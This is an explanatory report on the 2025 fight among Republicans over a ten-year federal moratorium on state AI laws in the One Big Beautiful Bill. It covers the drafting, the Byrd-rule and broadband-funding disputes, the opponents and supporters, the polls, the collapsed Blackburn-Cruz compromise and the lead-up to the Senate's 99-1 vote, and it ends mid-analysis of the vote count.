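# The Republican split over the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

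## What would the moratorium have done, and how did it get into the budget bill?

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their artificial intelligence (AI) laws for ten years, and members of their own party helped defeat the attempt. The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill (H.R. 1), the Republican tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, and President Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July. The White House and Republican leaders then looked for other ways to override state AI laws, and in December Trump signed an executive order against those laws.

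States had begun passing AI laws, while Congress had passed no general one. According to Reason (2025), state legislatures considered 635 AI bills in 2024, nearly 100 of which became law, and about 1,000 more were proposed in 2025. Many of these laws were narrow. For example, half of the states had rules on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a count by the watchdog group Public Citizen reported in Fortune (2025). Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, but they had little room for dissent, with only 53 of the 100 Senate seats and a House majority of a few votes.

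### Where the idea came from

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress often preempts state rules to set a national one, as it did for food labels in 1990. It can also preempt state rules without replacing them, as the moratorium would have done for AI.

The proposal appears to go back to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who set it out in May 2024 in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. Thierer wanted Congress to hold back burdensome new AI rules, both federal and state, during a "learning period" while policymakers found out which problems needed regulation. Existing civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply, and states would keep some traditional fields such as education, insurance and policing. One of his models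 was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. In April 2025 he made the case to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer 2025). The moratorium began moving through that committee a month later, and the version that emerged bound only the states.

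Technology companies had asked the Trump administration for preemption in their comments on its AI Action Plan, but most asked for less than the moratorium offered. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Google wanted a national framework for the most advanced models, OpenAI wanted a voluntary framework, and the trade group TechNet wanted a pause until national standards existed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became a leading backer of the moratorium in the House, had told a conference in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

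Sources disagree about whether Congress had ever preempted state laws without replacing them. Obsolete calls this essentially unprecedented, which is too strong. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, point to the internet tax law and to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, in which Congress removed state barriers without writing an equivalent federal code. But these laws dealt with one kind of tax and one industry. AI, as Thierer had conceded in 2024, touches almost every field, so a ban on regulating it affects hiring, medicine, insurance and elections.

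### What the House passed

The moratorium is subsection (c) of Section 43201 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*. The section first gives the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) forbids any state, city or county to enforce, for ten years from enactment, a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that have entered interstate commerce. The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones, which states could still have passed.

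The definitions are broad. An AI system can be hardware, a data system or any other tool, as long as it runs at least "in part" on AI. An automated decision system is any computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". The definition covers statistical modeling and data analytics as well as AI, so a conventional credit score would seem to qualify.

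Two exceptions follow. Paragraph (2)(A) spares a law that meets three conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline permits and similar procedures so as to ease its adoption;
- it places no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard or civil liability, unless federal law imposes that requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on comparable systems that do not use AI;
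- it charges no fee or bond unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

Paragraph (2)(B) separately exempts any provision to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty. Republicans added this exemption, and the reference to interstate commerce, after the committee stage. The earlier wording, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, flatly banned enforcing any law "regulating" AI.

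The moratorium would have let Colorado keep its 2024 AI Act on the books but barred the state from enforcing it for ten years. The act covers "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially shape decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers must document these systems, and companies that use them must assess the risk of discrimination and notify the people affected. The state attorney general enforces these duties through civil penalties. The moratorium would have applied because high-risk systems are, almost by definition, automated decision systems. The exception in (2)(A) would not have protected the act, which exists to restrain AI and places documentation duties on it that comparable software does not bear. The exception in (2)(B) would not have protected it either, because the penalties are civil. The act later drew a separate legal challenge. Colorado's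 Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed the act with open misgivings, supported the moratorium.

It is less clear whether the moratorium would have spared an ordinary fraud statute. Suppose a lender's chatbot gives customers false interest rates. If the state prosecutes the lender for criminal fraud, (2)(B) protects the prosecution. If the attorney general sues under a civil statute against deceptive practices, the answer depends on how a court reads the text. Frazier and Thierer list the conditions in (2)(A) as separate exceptions, any one of which would save a law, and conclude that general consumer protection law would survive. But the bill joins the conditions with "and". Read literally, it spares a civil fraud statute only if its main purpose is to facilitate AI, which is not the main purpose of any fraud statute.

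A court would have had good reasons to avoid that result. It could have held that a ban on deception regulates deception, not AI, so the moratorium did not apply to it. It could also have noted that the literal reading gives the words about generally applicable law almost no effect. The civil case would therefore probably have gone ahead, but only after the lender's lawyers had argued a point that the drafters could have settled by changing one word.

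The Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29 to 24 to approve its part of the bill, which included the moratorium. The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214, so a single Republican could have stopped it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted yes and later said she regretted it.

### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

The moratorium was included in a budget bill because it could hardly have passed the Senate any other way. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate. Reconciliation, a procedure under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, limits debate time, so a bill that uses it can pass by simple majority, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) explains. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no effect on federal spending or revenue, or whose effect is "merely incidental" to another policy aim. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan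 Senate official, advises on which provisions comply. A provision that violates the rule needs 60 votes to stay in the bill.

The House text fit poorly with the Byrd rule because its $500 million was for Commerce Department computer systems, a purchase that did not depend on whether states regulated AI. Supporters could argue that a uniform national market would increase growth and therefore tax revenue, but that effect is almost by definition incidental. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) concluded that the House version would likely have broken the rule.

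A provision that moves no money itself may still stay in the bill if it is a necessary term or condition of one that does, as eligibility criteria for a grant are. On 5 June, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, used this exception. He dropped the outright ban and attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. Cruz's text added $500 million to BEAD, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and withheld funds from any state that did not comply with a ten-year pause. Cruz told Privacy Daily that he introduced the moratorium this way because it had a better chance of surviving the parliamentarian's review (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025).

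Besides tying the House ban to broadband funding, the new text changed its wording. It named the common law as an example of generally applicable law and no longer required such law to treat AI and comparable systems the same way. But it kept the troublesome "and" and left out the exemption for criminal penalties, according to the full text in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that a later draft replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause".

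News came out on Saturday 21 June that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had cleared the provision. Many insiders had expected her to reject it. Jason Van Beek told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him. He had been a Senate aide for two decades and was lobbying against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group.

### $500 million or $42 billion?

The pressure on states depended on how much money the condition covered. Cruz said it covered only the new $500 million. A state would have to pause its AI laws "if - and only if" it chose to take a share of that sum, according to *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary of the proposal. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the text put the whole $42.45 billion at stake.

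Both sides could cite clauses in the draft. The federal government had already formally committed, or "obligated", the original BEAD money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would lay the cables. Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that states would also have to promise to comply with the moratorium to take this second step. Her example was Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD funds and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, the money would be frozen until Utah agreed to stop enforcing that law, even if the state never sought money from the new fund.

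In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, agreed with Cruz that the funding condition, subsection (p), applied only to money made available after enactment. But subsection (g) let the Commerce Department withdraw grants from any state "not in compliance" and did not limit that power to new grants. A state that accepted even a small part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium by accident could therefore lose its entire BEAD award. Bullock and Arnold also saw some risk for states that refused the new money, because Commerce could take back an old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and attach the moratorium when it awarded the money again.

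This reading is more persuasive because it explains why (p) has a date limit and (g) does not. Cantwell's reading works only if "obligated" covers payments from a state to its contractors, which is possible but less plausible.

In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, the lawyers Arnold and Bullock (2025) also raised a problem that got less attention. The text still said that no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, and courts have let private companies sue under similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could then have sued to block a state law without waiting for Commerce to act. Arnold and Bullock argued that a grant between Washington and a state cannot give outsiders a right to sue as one of its terms, and that this too broke the Byrd rule.

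MacDonough reopened her review within days. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the evening of 25 June, and Cantwell told reporters the next day that the parliamentarian had asked for a rewrite, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. Cruz's office declined to discuss private consultations. On 27 June Senate Democrats announced that the provision could stay as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

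The rewritten text protected states that turned down the new money, but states that took it still risked their older BEAD funds. Cruz's office acknowledged this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. Cantwell now objected that the commerce secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new money. The two senators still disagreed on 30 June, by which time Cruz had also agreed to a five-year version of the moratorium.

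### What Texas stood to lose

In June 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Cruz's home state, signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, due to take effect in January 2026. It forbids people to build or deploy AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce child sexual abuse material, and the attorney general enforces it with civil penalties. The pause would have covered most of these rules because they single out AI. It would not have covered the act's program for testing AI products under lighter rules, because that program eases deployment.

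Texas could have kept enforcing its law and given up its share of the $500 million, or taken the money and shelved the law for a decade. If it had taken the money, a single enforcement action by a state agency or a city might have put at risk its original BEAD award of $3.3 billion, the largest in the country. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, told The Texas Tribune that the provision was "federal overreach" and would leave Texas unable to enforce its protections against AI-generated child pornography. The House text would have allowed such a ban where it carried criminal penalties. Cruz's text of 5 June had no such exemption, so the state would have had to argue that its ban counted as generally applicable law.

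The BEAD money was hardest to refuse for rural states with small budgets, many of them Republican. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts, but Obsolete put Montana's award at 22 percent of its state budget and New York's at 0.3 percent. Texas was rich enough to refuse the money. California and New York, whose laws the moratorium's supporters most wanted to stop, could also have declined it and kept regulating.

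## Which Republicans opposed the moratorium, which backed it, and why?

Republican leaders in Congress and the White House's technology advisers backed the moratorium. A handful of Republican senators and House members opposed it, as did a much larger number of Republican state officials. Most of these opponents liked the rest of the budget bill. Both camps appealed to conservative principle. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the moratorium the "correct small government position", as Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri thought federalism required leaving states free to try different rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into 'big, beautiful bill' could be deleted* (2025).

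### The case for a pause

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the measure, and Jay Obernolte defended it in committee. Ted Cruz took it up in the Senate. In the administration its advocates were Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their argument had four steps:

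1. States are passing many different AI laws, and the cost of complying with all of them falls hardest on small companies.
2. Those costs slow American companies in a race with China.
3. AI products cross state lines, so Congress should write the rules.
4. Congress needs time to do so, and a pause keeps states from entrenching their own rules first.

Obernolte asked his colleagues to imagine a federal agency having to follow 50 sets of AI rules, as he thought private companies did. He said the burden would hurt entrepreneurs most, according to CalMatters' *Californians Would Lose AI Protections Under Bill Advancing in Congress*. Kratsios told senators in September that differing state laws give "more power" to large companies that can afford to comply (Roll Call, 2025). This is plausible because large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more sales. But supporters exaggerated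 the number of laws. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* refers to "over 1,000 AI-related laws", but most of these were only bills. Many of the laws that did pass, such as the rules on campaign deepfakes, cost a typical startup little.

A few broad measures worried supporters more. Cruz named two to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025): Colorado's AI Act, and a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, which would have required safety tests of the most expensive models. Thierer later made a better version of this argument in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He said that California and New York are such large markets that companies will follow their rules everywhere, so two legislatures end up regulating the whole country. This objection is to one strict rule rather than a patchwork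 of 50 conflicting ones, and it is harder for a defender of states' rights to answer because voters in Texas cannot remove legislators in Sacramento.

The part of the argument about China had the least evidence behind it. Obernolte called a patchwork of state laws the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that "deep blue states" might smother the technology, and said some of the supporting analysis was classified, so the public could not judge it. Cruz compared AI to the internet of the 1990s, when the Clinton administration regulated lightly, Europe regulated heavily and American companies pulled ahead. The comparison does not account for those companies' other advantages, such as a large home market and plentiful venture capital. In May 2025, with dozens of state AI laws already in force, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told Cruz that the United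 States was still ahead of China, though not by much, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. The argument therefore depended mainly on laws that states had yet to pass or enforce.

Supporters had a stronger case on interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Guthrie relied on this power in Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). Even Nick Brown, Washington's Democratic attorney general and an opponent, accepted that Congress could preempt state AI laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). He objected to Congress doing so without offering any protection of its own.

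Guthrie replied to this objection, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing." He said the pause only had to last until his committee had written a federal standard, which might take less than ten years. Obernolte argued that the pause should come first because he expected states to resist a federal AI law if they had time to build up their own regulatory systems. Congress had failed to pass a privacy law the year before, and he blamed states that felt "a creative ownership" over their own privacy laws, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

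Obernolte's argument about the politics was reasonable, but the bill contained no federal standard and no deadline for writing one. Blocking state laws for a decade would also have given AI companies less reason to accept federal rules. In February 2026, Obernolte told a conference that the measure had begun as "a messaging amendment" that he never expected to leave committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). By then he wanted Congress to pass preemption and federal rules in the same bill, as many critics of the moratorium had asked.

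Free-market groups mostly sided with Cruz. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* lists endorsements from the Club for Growth, Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the measure because it would weaken states' ability to protect their citizens.

### The Republican opponents in Congress

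The most determined opponents in the Senate were Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky, who agreed on little else about AI. Hawley worried about jobs and wanted more oversight. "I'm only for AI if it's good for the people," he told reporters, according to The Hill's *AI moratorium sparks GOP battle over states' rights* (2025). Ron Johnson did not want any federal standard and preferred to "let the states experiment". Reason reported that Paul saw the moratorium as federal overreach that would hinder such experiments.

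Blackburn, by contrast, wanted Congress to regulate. She was sponsoring federal bills on children's online safety and on digital copies of artists, and she objected to stopping the states before such bills had passed. She was easier to bargain with than Ron Johnson or Paul because exempting the state laws she wanted to protect would meet much of her objection.

Other Republican senators were less certain. Rick Scott of Florida said Congress should let states innovate. John Cornyn worried about the effect on Texas's new AI law, and he told The Texas Tribune that he doubted Congress could keep up with the technology. On the other side, Mike Rounds of South Dakota said he liked local control but it was "not workable" for AI, according to NOTUS. Republicans could lose only three of their senators' votes on the whole budget bill, so even a small group of opponents had leverage.

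### Marjorie Taylor Greene's reversal

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and at the time a prominent Trump ally, voted for the bill on 22 May without knowing that it contained the moratorium. She admitted this on X on 3 June. Greene wrote that she would have voted no had she known, and that she would vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it, according to the Washington Examiner (2025).

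With a margin of one vote in the House, Greene alone could have defeated the bill if nobody else switched sides.

Asked the next day whether he would remove the clause for Greene, Mike Johnson said no, adding that he and the president both supported it "in its current form" (Caldwell, 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). He pointed out that states could still pass criminal laws and generally applicable laws, and suggested that federal legislation would follow. Greene replied that she had not read any such federal bill and would not "destroy federalism" on the promise of one. She argued that governors who wanted AI jobs would keep their rules light anyway, and that other states had the right to regulate more. She later called the clause a "poison pill" in an interview collected by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that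 campaigns against large technology companies.

Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said several House members had told his staff that they, like Greene, had missed the moratorium in the package, according to the Deseret News. Guthrie said it had been there from the beginning and should have surprised nobody.

### Three letters from the states

Attorneys general objected first. On 16 May, 40 of them sent Congress a letter led by Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire and the Democratic attorneys general of Colorado and Vermont. The signatories listed in *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) include 15 Republican state attorneys general, roughly half of those in office, but not Ken Paxton of Texas. Skrmetti's office warned that the moratorium would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level".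 This was an exaggeration, because federal law and at least some general state law would still have applied. After the letter was sent, House Republicans exempted criminal penalties from the moratorium. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that they did so after consulting consumer protection groups, partly to protect laws against child sexual abuse material.

In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Of these, 130 were Republicans, 129 were Democrats and one was an independent, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, led the letter with a Democrat from South Dakota. They said states respond to new problems faster than Congress, and noted that Congress had done little about the harms of social media. Advocacy groups organized the letter, and its 130 Republican signers are a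 small share of the party's roughly 4,000 state legislators, so the near-even split is limited evidence of Republican opinion overall. There is better evidence for one Republican state, Utah, where 62 of 104 legislators signed a separate letter against the moratorium by Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google.

The letter with the most political weight came on 27 June from 17 of the 27 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. The Republican governors (2025) called the budget bill "a win for the American people", praised its tax cuts and border security, and asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium, "one small portion of it". They shared Trump's aim of American dominance in AI and accepted that China was a serious competitor, but wrote that the country "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of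 its people in this fight". They also complained that Congress was "burying" the moratorium in the bill without a proper debate.

The governors had their own state laws to defend. According to the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, Sanders signed acts that year on the ownership of AI-generated work, the use of people's likenesses without consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Texas Governor Greg Abbott did not sign the letter, though he had just approved a state AI law.

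Some signatories would have accepted a narrower measure. Cox agreed that a "hodgepodge" of state laws could make the country lose its lead, and he wanted the final text to block bad regulation but leave Utah's laws alone. Kirk Cullimore, the Republican state senator behind most of those laws, had discussed the moratorium with House committee members in Washington. He thought it was meant to stop "foundational regulations", which restrict the kind of technology that companies can develop. Utah had none, and Cullimore said a funding condition limited to such rules would be appropriate, but he thought the drafters had written the ban too broadly.

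### The objections and the replies

Many Republican opponents appealed first to states' rights. Alan Wilson, South Carolina's attorney general, called the moratorium "federal overreach". Utah state senator Heidi Balderree called it "a constitutional issue", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*, and Guffey planned to pass AI rules solely to challenge the moratorium in court. Supporters answered that the Senate version was voluntary because a state could turn down the money. Lutnick undercut that answer on 25 June when he praised the bill for creating a national standard and ending the chaos of different state laws, as MLex's *Lutnick's remarks show reconciliation bill's 'true intention' for AI* (2025) noted. The states' rights argument is most convincing for laws with local effects, such as a duty to tell Utah customers that they are talking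 to a chatbot. It is weaker for rules about how companies build models, because a company cannot easily build a separate model for each state.

**Child safety** was the most emotional objection. Guffey warned that children would die if states could not regulate AI, and cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after long conversations with an AI companion. Cruz's committee replied that states could keep enforcing "tech-neutral" laws on child online safety and sexual abuse material, meaning laws that apply whether or not AI is involved. That exemption would protect a general ban on abusive images, but it would help less with harms from AI products themselves. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposed the moratorium, pointed to state laws that require AI companions to disclose that they are not human. Such laws have to single out AI, so the exemption would be unlikely to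 cover them.

The dispute over artists' likenesses centered on the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law against using AI to imitate performers without permission. Blackburn feared that the moratorium would stop Tennessee from enforcing it. Cruz said the text "explicitly and unambiguously" exempted the act as a generally applicable law. Skrmetti, who would have had to defend the act in court, still thought the definitions were too broad after Cruz revised them.

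Skrmetti had doubts about the whole exemption. At a press conference with Blackburn on 18 June, he described cases in which, he said, landlords and meat producers had used AI to fix prices. He thought existing law clearly covered some of this conduct, but he expected technology companies to argue that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case involving a product with an AI component. The exemption's loose drafting gave this worry some basis. The R Street Institute feared instead that states would disguise AI rules as general laws. It read the exemption as covering civil rights law, product recalls, ordinary lawsuits for damages and laws against deception.

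Many opponents also **distrusted large technology companies**. Skrmetti said the moratorium would leave Americans "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech" for ten years. Many Republican voters were suspicious too. In a poll for the Tech Oversight Project, 54 percent of Trump voters thought that large technology companies were just trying to appeal to Trump. Obernolte and Kratsios answered that the moratorium would mainly help small companies. Startup groups supported it, but so did Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm. Bloomberg Government called the moratorium a top priority for Andreessen Horowitz. A rule that relieves small companies can also free large ones from obligations they could easily afford.

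The last objection was **uncertainty about the next ten years**. "We have no idea what AI will be capable of," Greene wrote, and Fiefia called a decade "a lifetime in technology". Supporters argued that the same uncertainty made legislators likely to regulate the wrong things, which was Thierer's original reason for a learning period. Both risks are real, but a bad state law is easier to correct. A state can repeal it at its next session, whereas a state facing a new danger under the House moratorium would have had to persuade Congress to change federal law.

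### What Republican voters told pollsters

Two polls from the weeks before the Senate vote found more Republican voters against the moratorium than for it. Organizations that opposed the moratorium paid for both.

Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports a survey of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights, published on 29 May. Among Republicans, 50 percent opposed and 31 percent supported a provision in the budget bill to preempt state AI regulation for ten years. Other questions were more leading. For example, 78 percent of Republicans agreed with a statement that ended "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

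YouGov asked a plainer question on 18 June for the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). It asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Of these, 55 percent opposed it, 18 percent supported it and 27 percent were not sure. Among Trump voters, opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 20 percentage points. The sample probably included fewer than 400 Trump voters, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be chance. The question did not mention China, the exemptions or the Senate's funding condition, any of which might have won the moratorium some support.

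The institute got almost the same result in November, when 57 percent of voters opposed putting preemption in a defense bill and 19 percent favored it, according to its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025).

It is harder to tell how much voters cared. In the Common Sense Media poll, 52 percent said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, but people often say this about any provision they have just told a pollster they dislike. Trump voters were also more likely than Harris voters to tell YouGov they were not sure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology-backed group that supported the moratorium, doubted in late June that it was among the ten most controversial parts of the bill.

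## Why did the Senate vote 99–1 to remove it?

Few Republican senators had publicly opposed the moratorium, yet 52 of the 53 voted to remove it on 1 July 2025. Late the night before, the opponents probably had a majority of only a few votes. Ted Cruz then conceded, and his colleagues had little reason to publicly support a provision that was certain to fail.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Marsha Blackburn dropped her plan to strike the moratorium and agreed on a new text with Cruz. It cut the pause from ten years to five and named kinds of state law that would count as generally applicable, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. In a statement to Axios (2025), Blackburn welcomed the exemption for laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Transformer's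 *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she also thought a deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

The text in the Congressional Record (2025) joins the exceptions with "or" instead of "and", so a generally applicable law no longer had to promote AI to survive. But the senators also added the condition that such a law address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" in carrying out its broader purposes. They did not define "undue" or "disproportionate", and they did not restore the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

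### Would the ELVIS Act have survived?

Blackburn most wanted to protect the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law on performers' voices. Suppose Tennessee had taken its share of the new broadband money and then tried to enforce the act against a company whose software clones country singers' voices. The company would argue that the moratorium blocked the case, and the state would reply that the exemption lists laws protecting a person's voice. A court would then have to decide whether the exemption's condition about burdens applied to every law on the list or only to the last item, "a body of common law".

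Bullock and Arnold published an answer that Sunday night. They thought the condition applied to the whole list, because a comma separates it from the last item and the common law is too general to single out AI. They argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail the condition, since it is aimed almost entirely at AI and AI companies would bear nearly all of its costs. On their reading, the laws Blackburn wanted to save would most likely have lost their protection.

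The R Street Institute disagreed, reading the new list as a clarification of what the moratorium already spared. It accused some opponents of trying to scare people about loopholes, but did not explain what effect the condition about burdens would have. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also thought the longer list made Blackburn's laws safer, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

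Their side has a reasonable case. A court might doubt that Congress would name laws on voice and likeness only to block them. Tennessee could also argue that the burden on AI companies is proportionate, even though its act falls mainly on them, because AI does most of the cloning. But the company could win by showing that the burden was either undue or disproportionate, and Bullock and Arnold expected that companies could bring such suits themselves. Blackburn had bargained for a clear exemption, but Tennessee would have had to defend its act in court, even if it eventually won.

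Maria Cantwell went further, warning in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law did not overburden technology companies. The amendment did not assign the burden of proof to anyone. She also listed robocall laws among those that would be lost, including a 1981 Arkansas ban on automated telemarketing calls. This seems doubtful, because a machine that dials numbers and plays a recording does not obviously "influence or replace human decision making", as the definition required.

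### How the deal collapsed

In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, The Verge's Tina Nguyen reconstructed the events of Monday 30 June. At 8 a.m., the conservative lawyer Mike Davis phoned Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and asked to take over the first hour of Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. Bannon disliked the moratorium but had assumed Blackburn's agreement settled the matter. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original".

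On the show, Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", the Associated Press reported. He later told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted Senate offices 9,000 times, a figure that comes only from him. Bannon, meanwhile, called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she abandoned the deal.

Advocacy groups were lobbying the same senators with a different argument. They sent Bullock and Arnold's analysis to Senate leaders, according to Transformer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, warned that the new condition left "even the ELVIS Act" exposed. A coalition of more than 130 organizations warned that it also exposed child safety laws, which often deliberately burden AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium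 Amendment* collects their statements.

Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn had withdrawn her support for the provision, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she backed it. Blackburn confirmed her withdrawal two hours later. She told Axios that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She now wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law before it blocked any state laws, so better wording would no longer have satisfied her. At about 9 p.m. she and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike the whole provision.

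Bannon and Davis took much of the credit. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, who had lobbied on the same side, told Nguyen that events "basically" went as the two men described. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Axios reported that she was motivated mainly by Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety.

The legal analysis probably mattered more to Blackburn's first doubts, because she had accepted the deal believing that the exemption worked. The podcast campaign made it safer for her to break with Cruz and may have affected how she justified it. On Sunday she had spoken of kids, creators and "other vulnerable individuals". By Monday night she had replaced that last phrase with "conservatives", whom Davis accused AI companies of wanting to silence.

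### Trump's silence

Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump did not endorse it in public. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz. Nguyen reported that supporters of the moratorium hoped for a statement at about 1 a.m. on Tuesday, but none came.

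Only Davis's own account connects his messages to Trump's silence, and Trump had other reasons to keep quiet. Trump's advisers were divided, and some feared that the moratorium would make it harder for states to protect children on social media, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025). He also wanted the budget bill on his desk by 4 July. Endorsing the moratorium that night would have meant siding against 17 Republican governors over a small part of the bill.

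An endorsement might still have changed the result. It probably would not have persuaded Rand Paul or Susan Collins of Maine, who later voted against Trump's entire bill. But Blackburn and Josh Hawley supported the rest of the bill, and the moratorium's opponents would have struggled to win without them.

When asked after the vote about Sacks's position, the White House said Trump was "fully supportive" of the Senate's version. But later in July, his administration's AI Action Plan revived a form of the moratorium, as The Verge's *Trump is bringing back the AI law moratorium* reported.

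### From a near tie to 99–1

The moratorium was already in the bill, so its opponents needed a majority to take it out. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with them. If every Democrat voted to strike the provision, the result depended on how many Republicans joined them:

| Republicans voting to strike | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50–50 | The amendment fails and the moratorium stays |
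| 4 | 51–49 | The amendment passes and the moratorium goes |

A tie was a real possibility. The Senate rejected three other amendments 50–50 in the same session, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

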